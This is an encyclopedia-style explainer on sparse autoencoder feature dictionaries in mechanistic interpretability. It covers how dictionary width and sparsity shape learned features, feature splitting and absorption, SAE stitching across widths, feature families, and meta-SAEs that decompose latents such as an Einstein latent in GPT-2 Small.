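# Hierarchical and nested feature dictionaries for neural networks: Matryoshka autoencoders, meta-autoencoders and feature families

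## What is the scale of a feature dictionary, and why is choosing one a problem?

Hierarchical and nested feature dictionaries are tools from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts people can understand. A feature dictionary is a long list of directions, learned from data, such that adding up a few of them approximately reproduces any internal state of the network. If the method works, each direction stands for something recognisable in the input, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. A short dictionary tends to have broad entries ("mathematics") and a long one narrow entries ("algebra", "geometry"). Most dictionaries have a single length, which the researcher fixes before training, while hierarchical and nested dictionaries hold several levels of detail together.

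### Activations and features

Each layer of a neural network processes an input into a list of numbers, or vector, called the layer's activations. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one vector per token. Each position in the vector is called a neuron, and a neuron often has no single meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

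The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm because only a few features are present in any one input. An activation vector is then roughly a sum of a few feature directions, and the interpreter has to work out the directions from very many such sums. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer with 512 neurons.

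### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for this task is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and turns it into a longer vector $f(x)$ in which nearly all the entries are zero. Its decoder turns $f(x)$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

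$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc} x + b^{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{dec} f(x) + b^{dec}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices $W$ and the two bias vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. Each row of the encoder matrix determines when and how strongly one unit fires, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is the direction that unit adds to the reconstruction. The row and column together make up a latent. It is useful to have a separate word from "feature" because a latent is meant to capture a feature but may not match it, and much of the trouble with SAEs comes from these mismatches.

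Training minimises a loss of the form

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$$

to which some designs add a small auxiliary term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The function $S$ is a penalty on using many latents at once, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the original recipe $S$ is the L1 norm, which for these non-negative values is simply their sum. Since one could shrink that sum for free by making the decoder directions longer, Bricken and colleagues held every direction at length 1.

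The scale of a dictionary, meaning how coarse or fine its features are, depends mostly on its width, which is the number of latents it contains, and its L0, which is the average number of latents active on one input. Under an L1 penalty, the researcher can only steer L0 indirectly, by trying values of $\lambda$, so later designs set it directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so every input has the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK instead keeps the $B \times K$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so the average stays at $K$ but individual inputs can have more or fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, because otherwise an input's features would depend on the other inputs in its batch.

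Feature dictionaries vary widely in width. Those of Bricken and colleagues ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) list a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million are live. They treat these numbers as facts about the fitted dictionaries, not as counts of the models' features.

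### Why the data do not fix the scale

Machine learning researchers usually choose a setting like width by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error. For SAEs, this method gives no stopping point, because the error keeps falling as the width grows. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. The squared error fell at every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between about 35 and 44.

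That may be because each wider dictionary found more of the network's real features, but the loss can also improve when there are no more to find. Shi and colleagues recount a constructed case in which every data point comes from one of two round clusters in 100-dimensional space, so the data contain exactly two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still has a lower total of error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two. This holds for every penalty weight up to about 7 on the grid tested, and more data would not change it, because the comparison already assumes unlimited data.

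Choosing an L0 is no easier. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well single latents detect the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. At low L0 the latents seldom fired wrongly but missed many cases, while at high L0 they caught most cases but also fired on many wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, but it also varied by letter, so the researchers warned against reading an optimal L0 from their results.

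In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), each by its own direction of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The activation for a blue square is the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction, ignoring bias terms. A dictionary with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, reconstructs every input exactly, with two latents firing on each input. A dictionary with nine latents, one per coloured shape, also reconstructs every input exactly, with only one latent firing.

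| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of one latent | a colour or a shape | a colour together with a shape |
| Active latents per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty at exact reconstruction | 2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| Squared error under TopK with K = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entry is √2 because the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2, so a single latent with a direction of length 1 has to fire at that strength. The nine-latent dictionary does better under either way of enforcing sparsity, except that under TopK with K = 2 both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs perfectly and have the same loss. Only the size of a narrow dictionary prevents training from learning the nine combinations, since six latents are too few to give each coloured shape its own. So the researcher's choice of width determines whether the dictionary contains "blue" or "blue square", even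 though the network and its data are the same in both cases.

Combined latents are sometimes less sparse than separate ones. Suppose there are two families of nine features each, and three features from each family are present at a time. With 18 separate latents, six would be active per input. With one latent for each of the 81 pairs that take a feature from each family, nine would be active. Which description is sparser therefore depends on how the features occur together, and sparsity doesn't show which description matches the features that the network's later layers use. A network could compute with "blue square" as a single feature if that were convenient for those layers.

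### Splitting, absorption and composition

Researchers distinguish several ways in which sparsity distorts a dictionary as it grows. One is feature composition, as in the coloured shapes example, where a single latent stands for a combination of independent features, such as "red triangle". *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, using SAEs trained on artificial data with two hidden dimensions. One of its authors later agreed with a critic that the real features in the first dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE was not composing anything there. The mistake is instructive because calling a latent "composed" requires knowing what the parts are, which nobody knows for a real network.

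In feature splitting, several specific latents replace one general latent. A narrow dictionary might have a latent for punctuation marks, while a wider one has latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The reconstruction still includes the general concept because, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the direction for punctuation is now part of each specific latent's decoder direction. But someone searching the dictionary for a punctuation latent will not find one, even if punctuation is the category that the network uses.

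Bricken and colleagues named this phenomenon feature splitting in 2023. Their narrowest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, there were three. One fired mainly on letters within base64 strings and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more. The split revealed something real about the network that a narrow dictionary would not have shown. Chanin and colleagues likewise regard some splitting as harmless. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and whether two latents are more useful than one combined latent depends on the purpose.

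Feature absorption is more troublesome, because the general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on all words starting with E except "Elephant".

The mechanism needs only a hierarchy, that is, a specific feature which never occurs without a general one. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with E" and $w_2$ the direction for "Elephant", perpendicular and of length 1. The activation for most E-words is $w_1$, and for "Elephant" it is $w_1 + w_2$. In the readable dictionary each direction has its own latent, and on "Elephant" both fire at strength 1. Now alter the latents by an amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1, following a construction that Shi and colleagues set out. Subtract $\delta w_2$ from the encoder row of the general latent, and add $\delta w_1$ to the decoder direction of the specific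 one. On "Elephant" the general latent now fires at only $1 - \delta$, and the specific latent supplies the missing $\delta w_1$. The reconstruction stays exact for every input. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of an ordinary E-word and $p_{11}$ that of "Elephant", the average L1 penalty is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

which is smallest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent is silent on "Elephant" altogether. Holding the specific latent's direction at length 1 makes the saving smaller without removing it: the penalty on "Elephant" then drops from 2 to √2, exactly as for the blue square. Shi and colleagues add that this compares solutions within a single family and does not prove that the best solution overall must absorb.

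Training does end up there in simple cases, though. Chanin and colleagues, who discovered and named absorption in 2024, built data from four known features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, the general latent stopped firing on the joint cases and the specific latent took over its direction. The other two latents were unaffected. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, and removing the "starts with S" component from that latent eliminated the effect, so the first-letter information had moved into the "short" latent.

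They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their measurement depends on hand-set thresholds and covers only first-letter spelling, so the rate for other concepts is unknown. They concluded that adjusting size or sparsity would not be enough to eliminate absorption. A very narrow dictionary isn't a solution either, since Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

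### The hope for a canonical set

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of "true features", and that narrower dictionaries return coarser versions of that set. If so, the exact width matters much less, because a narrow dictionary summarises what a wide one gives in detail. But the same splitting has another possible explanation. The specific latents of a wide dictionary may be combinations of a smaller number of simple features, combined because that lowers the sparsity penalty. In that case, a dictionary can be too wide as well as too narrow.

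Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there are no alternative versions of the set, complete means that no necessary feature is missing, and atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. In the coloured-shapes example, both dictionaries are complete, but "blue square" is not atomic. If training returns six latents at one width and nine at another, the method has not produced a unique set.

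"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" swaps latents between dictionaries of different widths and decomposes the latents of a large one. The results are evidence against any single width yielding a canonical set of latents, though the paper leaves open whether such a set exists. It calls the choice of dictionary size subjective for now and recommends trying several widths on the task at hand.

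### The human-interpretability criterion

Without a canonical set of features to aim for, researchers have largely judged scale by interpretability, choosing dictionaries whose features people, or language models standing in for them, can recognise and describe. Bricken and colleagues first tried a measure based on information theory, which favoured the dictionary that gave the shortest total description of the data and the autoencoder. The measure did not match what they saw when they inspected the latents, and some runs with hundreds of active latents per input scored better than much sparser runs. They instead used a combination of signals. The first on their list was manual inspection, with the question "Do the features seem interpretable?" The others were how often latents fire, the reconstruction error, and results on toy models where the true features are known.

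Manual inspection usually means reading top activating examples. A web page for each latent shows the passages that activate it most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and often the output words it makes more or less likely. The reader looks for what the passages have in common.

Nobody can do this for millions of latents, so language models now do much of the reading. In automated interpretability scoring, a language model receives passages, along with how strongly the latent fired on them, and writes a short description. A model then predicts from the description alone where the latent will fire in other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the latent's actual activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) already used a scoring method of this kind, from OpenAI, to interpret their dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features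 in Language Models*.

Both procedures can mislead. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons of the language model BERT. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% for randomly chosen directions and 14% for random collections of sentences. So a convincing set of top examples is weak evidence that a direction has any meaning within the network. Automated scores have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

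Top activating examples also don't reveal absorption, because they show only where a latent fires. The "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", but every passage on its page would still look right.

A more basic problem, which even perfect scores would not fix, is that concepts at different scales can be equally readable. People can describe "blue" as well as "blue square", and "punctuation mark" as well as "comma". The criterion can rule out dictionaries whose latents nobody can read, but it does little to help choose between two readable dictionaries at different scales without some view of which readable concepts matter.

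### Keeping several scales

The advice to try several widths is workable, but following it takes a lot of computing power. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, according to figures that Shi and colleagues compiled. Most of that went to covering the models' many layers. Trying several widths also leaves the user with separate dictionaries, with nothing to link the punctuation latent in one to the comma latent in another.

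The alternative is to keep several scales at once. One way is to train dictionaries of different widths and group their matching latents into families. Another is to train a single large dictionary and then break its latents into smaller parts. A third is to build the levels into training, as Bussmann and colleagues do with the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. It is a single dictionary whose first latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest. This favors keeping a latent for punctuation even after a latent for commas has appeared.

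## What do dictionaries of different widths share, and what does each miss?

The simplest way to capture features at several levels of detail is to train dictionaries of different widths on the same activations and then match their latents. Experiments that move latents between dictionaries suggest that many latents in a wide dictionary refine something in a narrower one, but far from all do. All of them would if narrow dictionaries were only coarser versions of wide ones, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

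### SAE stitching

Bussmann and Leask (2024) introduced SAE stitching in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and Leask and colleagues then used it in their paper on canonical units. Two SAEs for the same layer both reconstruct activations as sums in the same space, so a researcher can add a latent from one to the other without conversion. Their bias vectors are nearly identical across widths, so it hardly matters which one the combined SAE uses.

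The main experiments used the eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries mentioned earlier. Each reconstructs the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) at layer 8 and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text.

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 94.2% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
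| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

Stitching begins by sorting the latents of the larger SAE. For each latent $i$, one computes the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE, and keeps the highest value:

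$$s_i = \max_j \frac{W^{dec}_{1,i} \cdot W^{dec}_{0,j}}{\|W^{dec}_{1,i}\| \, \|W^{dec}_{0,j}\|}$$

The index 0 marks the smaller SAE and 1 the larger. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If $s_i$ is below a threshold $\theta$, the latent counts as novel. Otherwise it counts as a reconstruction latent, meaning that it represents information the smaller SAE already captures.

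To choose $\theta$, Bussmann and Leask added each latent of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time, and measured the change in error. Dissimilar latents nearly always helped, while similar ones tended to hurt, and the balance tipped at a similarity of about 0.7. With the threshold there, the results were:

| Effect of adding the latent | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
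|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

Adding a reconstruction latent usually raises the error because the smaller dictionary already supplies its information, which the hybrid then counts twice. But almost a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error. Low similarity is therefore a good sign that a latent adds information, while high similarity is a weaker sign that it is redundant. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the similarity above which latents tended to raise the error was lower, and Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4.

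The next step was to add all 657 novel latents to the 768-latent dictionary, which cut its error by almost 10%, a little over half of the 18% gap between the two dictionaries. L0 rose at this stage because the hybrid had more latents available to fire and had lost none.

The reconstruction latents then have to replace their counterparts instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues connect a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold. Latents that are connected, directly or through others, form a group, and the group's members from the larger SAE replace its members from the smaller one. Some groups are pairs of near-duplicates, such as two latents with a similarity of 0.99 that both fire on the word "with". In other groups, one latent splits into two more specific ones.

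Some latents in the larger SAE also resemble several in the smaller one, which plain splitting would not produce. This can happen with the coloured shapes, where the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, to both "blue" and "square", just enough to link it to each. All six simple latents and all nine combined ones then form a single group, and swapping the six for the nine cuts L0 from 2 to 1 without changing the error.

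In GPT-2, too, swapping nearly always lowers L0. Its effect on reconstruction error is less clear. Leask and colleagues report that swaps improve reconstruction on average, but their plot of individual swaps shows the error generally rising, and Bussmann and Leask also found that most swaps raised it. A few swaps that greatly reduced the error could explain the difference. By alternating insertions and swaps, Leask and colleagues moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings, gradually mixing the dictionaries in each pair of successive sizes.

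### A latent with no counterpart

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent dictionary respond to "suggest", "note" and "report" (similarity 0.35), to "surely" and "probably" (0.30), and to words about protection and privacy (0.30). None of these is a general version of "make sure". The reconstruction errors suggest that the smaller dictionary misses the information altogether:

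| Dictionary | Error when "make sure" latent is inactive | Error when it is active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both dictionaries do worse on text where the latent fires, but the extra error is twice as large for the dictionary that lacks the latent. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents. They conclude that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, because part of the dictionaries' error comes from missing features and not only from coarse ones.

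### How much of a wider dictionary is new?

In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues cite the stitching work for the claim that only one-third of the larger SAE's latents are novel when the width doubles. The number probably comes from the original post, where Bussmann and Leask put the novel share at about 35%. In the pair they count in full, however, 657 of 1,536 latents (43%) are novel. The lower figure may be an average over other pairs, but they don't explain how they got it.

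Even if a third of the larger dictionary's latents are novel, they could fill most of the added places, because keeping everything from the smaller dictionary would take up half of the larger one. Suppose each of the 768 original latents has one counterpart in the larger dictionary. Then 657 of the 768 added latents, or 86%, are novel. If novel latents made up 35% of the larger dictionary, the figure would be 70%. Under this assumption, most of the added capacity goes to new information, at least at these small widths, and a minority goes to finer versions of old latents.

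Some of the novelty may come from chance rather than width. SAEs begin training from random values set by a number called the seed, and two SAEs that differ only in their seeds can learn different latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the latents passed the 0.7 threshold, so chance seems to explain little of the 43%. This may not hold for large dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The share also depends on the matching rule. In a blog post on the same question, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, matched latents between two SAEs and found that only 53% had a similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights. Leask and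 colleagues used an easier test, which compared only decoder directions and let any number of latents share a nearest neighbour.

### What a wider dictionary loses

Stitching classifies the latents of the larger dictionary, so it doesn't directly show what the smaller one has that the larger one lacks. Bussmann and colleagues examined this in a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They trained dictionaries of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents at each of three kinds of location in the model, and built an interactive tool that traces a latent across dictionary sizes.

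In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The 1,000-latent dictionary also has a latent for female words, but that latent doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which each have their own. Someone who looked only at the wider dictionary could miss that the model treats "Lily" as a female name. The narrower dictionary shows this but has no separate latent for "Lily".

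This is another example of feature absorption, here appearing as a change between two widths. It is a single hand-picked example, but it fits the earlier finding that absorption is more common in wider dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report a broader sweep in which the mean absorption rate reached about 0.35.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyses the conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, splitting results from modelling the activations as sparse sums of parts, and would happen whether or not the network uses the general concept. The splitting therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a general concept of female words.

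No single width is best. Leask and colleagues used eight datasets to test how well a single latent could predict known properties of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of an Amazon review, and the effect of width differed between datasets. Results were also mixed in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, which tested dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Wider dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but for most designs they were worse at isolating one concept from others.

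### Building feature families

A feature family is a group of latents that represent one concept at several levels of detail. The connected groups from stitching are feature families, and so are the trees in the TinyStories tool, which link latents by when they fire. Bussmann and Leask described another family in reply to a reader's question about days of the week. The 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has latents for single days and others that cover several days. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the single-day directions.

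O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, using it more narrowly for groups within one dictionary. They worked with embeddings (single vectors that each summarise a whole text) of the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Their main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. To compare widths, they matched each latent in a larger dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one. Some latents recurred almost unchanged, others captured part of what their neighbour captured, and a few were largely unrelated to it.

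To find families, O'Neill and colleagues counted how often two latents fired on the same abstract. If $C_{ij}$ is that count for latents $i$ and $j$, and $f_i$ is the number of abstracts on which $i$ fires, the strength of the link is

$$C^{norm}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They dropped links below 0.1 and kept the strongest remaining ones that form a tree, with no loops. Each link then runs from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often, so a family consists of a frequent parent and everything below it. They removed the parents and repeated the search, three rounds in all, to find smaller families inside the large ones, and discarded near-copies.

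The families typically had five to seven members. In astronomy, the children fired together with their parent roughly 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, as expected for a general topic with separate subtopics. In computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy is much less clear. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could reliably describe. Only latents whose descriptions accurately predict when they fire can join a family, so the latents are filtered for human interpretability before any structure is measured. The procedure identifies parents by how often they fire alongside their children, so it will tend to miss a parent whose cases the children have absorbed.

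O'Neill and colleagues adjusted literature searches by turning single latents or whole families up or down in the embedding of a query. Adjusting a single latent changed the results in the intended direction more reliably than asking a language model to rewrite the query, with about 20% higher accuracy at a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original query. Adjusting a whole family was about as accurate as adjusting a single latent, but it beat rewriting only when the aim was to remove a topic. The researchers suggest that removing a topic means suppressing all its subtopics, while adding a general topic doesn't require every subtopic to be present.

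Latents from dictionaries of different widths can also be combined into a new dictionary. Bussmann and Leask started from their 768-latent dictionary, went through the wider ones in order, added every latent with a similarity below 0.7 to all those collected so far, and then retrained the decoder. The resulting "Frankenstein" SAE with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the original SAE with 98,304. However, these hybrids use many more latents per input (L0). One with 10,485 latents used about 110 per input, compared with 44 for the ordinary 12,288-latent dictionary. A reader objected that error and L0 should be judged together, since one is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Bussmann and Leask agreed that combining latents this way was not necessarily a good way to improve that trade-off. The same reader thought that the most useful dictionaries might still combine several scales,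 because at any one width some features are already split too finely while others are too rare to have appeared.

### What separate dictionaries leave undone

In *SAEBench*, the computation needed to train a dictionary grows in proportion to its width. By that measure, training the whole GPT-2 series, with 195,840 latents in total, takes only about twice as much computation as training its widest dictionary alone. People or language models also have about twice as many latents to describe, many of them near-duplicates.

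A harder problem is that each dictionary minimises its own loss, and training doesn't reward it for matching the others. A general latent in one dictionary may have no clear descendants in the next, or a specific latent may have several candidate parents. When building their trees, Bussmann and colleagues assigned each latent with several candidate parents to the highest-scoring one, and they caution against reading the trees as a full picture of the model.

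The links also depend on a similarity threshold. Bussmann and Leask called their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. At that value, a latent that combines two perpendicular directions in equal parts just counts as familiar. One that combines three has a similarity of only $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, to each part, so it counts as novel even if the smaller dictionary already has all three. The 0.4 threshold for Gemma Scope would count equal combinations of up to six directions as familiar. Adding each latent and measuring the change in error offers some protection against mistaking a combination of existing features for a novel one.

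The choice of similarity measure matters just as much. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or always fire together and have perpendicular directions. In practice, decoder similarity and activation similarity often agree. Leask and colleagues found that they correlated closely ($R^2$ of 0.87) between the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, for latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5. But the measures disagree when a latent splits. In an idealised model from Suvorikova and colleagues, a general latent splits into several that keep its direction and divide its cases among them. If a weekday latent split equally into seven, each new latent would have a decoder similarity of 1 to the original, but an activation similarity of only $1/\sqrt{7}$, about 0.38.

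Their alternative lets a latent correspond to several others to different degrees. Each latent receives a weight proportional to its average squared activation. An optimal-transport calculation then distributes that weight over the latents of the other dictionary, minimizing the average dissimilarity between matched latents. In one example, two latents both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but it makes up only 55% of the second's weight. A single similarity score would hide this imbalance. Their experiments compare dictionaries with different seeds at the same width, so nobody yet knows how well the method would trace families across widths. Researchers using the method must also choose a similarity measure and the texts on which to compare the dictionaries, and the resulting fractions do not establish that two latents mean the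 same thing.

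## Can a learned feature be broken down into smaller features?

Stitching revealed latents that resemble several simpler latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". If many latents in a wide dictionary are combinations like this, researchers should be able to break them down. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, tried to do so by training a second, smaller SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the latents of the first. Leask and colleagues then used meta-SAEs to argue that SAE latents lack atomicity, one of the three requirements for a canonical set.

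### How a meta-SAE works

A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE, one for each latent, instead of on activation vectors, one for each token of text. It turns the decoder direction $d_i$ of each latent $i$ into a sparse reconstruction $\hat{d}_i$, just as an ordinary SAE does with each activation vector. Its units, called meta-latents, fire on latents rather than tokens. Latents and meta-latents have directions in the same activation space, so researchers can compare them directly.

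Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to decompose the 49,152-latent GPT-2 dictionary from the stitching experiments. The dictionary's decoder supplies only one training example per latent, so they went through the whole set 2,000 times. The meta-SAE uses BatchTopK and has 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which are active for each latent.

The meta-SAE has to be much narrower than the dictionary it decomposes, because with 49,152 meta-latents it could copy every latent. With 2,304 meta-latents, each one has to help reconstruct about 85 latents on average, so training favours directions that many latents share. For the nine coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents and two active at a time could recover the three colours and three shapes exactly. Nobody knows the right numbers for GPT-2. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues chose theirs after limited experimentation, judging by reconstruction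 and how interpretable the results were.

### The Einstein latent

One latent in the large dictionary fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds it from six meta-latents:

| What the meta-latent represents | Strength on the Einstein latent |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
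| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Representing Einstein with separate latents for "famous", "German" and "scientist" would require all three to fire each time a text discusses him. A single latent whose direction includes all three concepts is sparser.

Some of the Einstein latent's parts are odd. One is electricity, though he worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics. Those concepts are rarer, and a small set of meta-latents has little room for them. The capital E relates only to his name, but it fits the first-letter absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in the latent for "short". Similarly, a latent for rugby decomposes into sports activities, sports leagues, actions, Ireland and words starting with R, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues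 describe some of their examples as slightly cherry-picked. The most frequent meta-latent, which fires on 2% of all latents, has no clear meaning.

The parts that a meta-SAE finds are smaller than the original latent only in the sense that several of them add up to it. "German" applies to far more text than "Einstein" does, so the meta-SAE describes a specific latent in terms of more general ones. It also lets one latent have several parents, whereas the trees that O'Neill and colleagues built would have to place Einstein under either physics or Germany.

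The same approach can show what happens when a latent splits. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the decoders of all eight GPT-2 dictionaries together. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had a single active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary with 49,152, it had split into seven latents. Several kept that meta-latent and added others, such as "verbs used as nouns" for the noun "talk" and "let's" or "I want to" for phrases like "let's talk about". This looks like a general feature acquiring qualifiers, but the researchers suspect that the training data are partly responsible. A general direction recurs in several of the eight dictionaries, so it appears more often in the meta-SAE's training data and is more likely to get a meta-latent of its own.

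### Evidence that the parts are meaningful

The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, which is more than chance alone would produce. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional space, the four best matches among 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of another random direction. Training would raise that figure, but probably not by much, because unrelated directions have little in common. Real decoder directions aren't spread evenly, though, since activations vary much more along some directions than others. A fairer baseline would be a meta-SAE trained on random directions with the same overall spread as the real ones, but Leask and colleagues don't report one.

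They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to test whether the parts were meaningful. It first described each latent from passages on which the latent fired. For each meta-latent, it then read about the latents on which that meta-latent was active and described what they had in common. Finally, given the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent, it had to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

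The test is easier than it sounds because the four wrong options came from random latents, so a rough match of topic would often be enough to find the right one. The target was also one of the latents that GPT-4o-mini had summarised when it described each meta-latent. A method that only grouped latents by topic might therefore do about as well. Good descriptions also don't show that a network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can have interpretability scores surprisingly similar to those for fully trained models.

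Comparing meta-latents with the latents of ordinary SAEs gives better evidence. Many of the 2,304 meta-latents closely match latents in the GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 latents, though the meta-SAE was not trained on the activations used to train that dictionary. Leask and colleagues also replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, which made reconstruction slightly worse. So latents from narrow dictionaries can serve as parts of latents from a wide one, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries combine what narrow ones keep separate.

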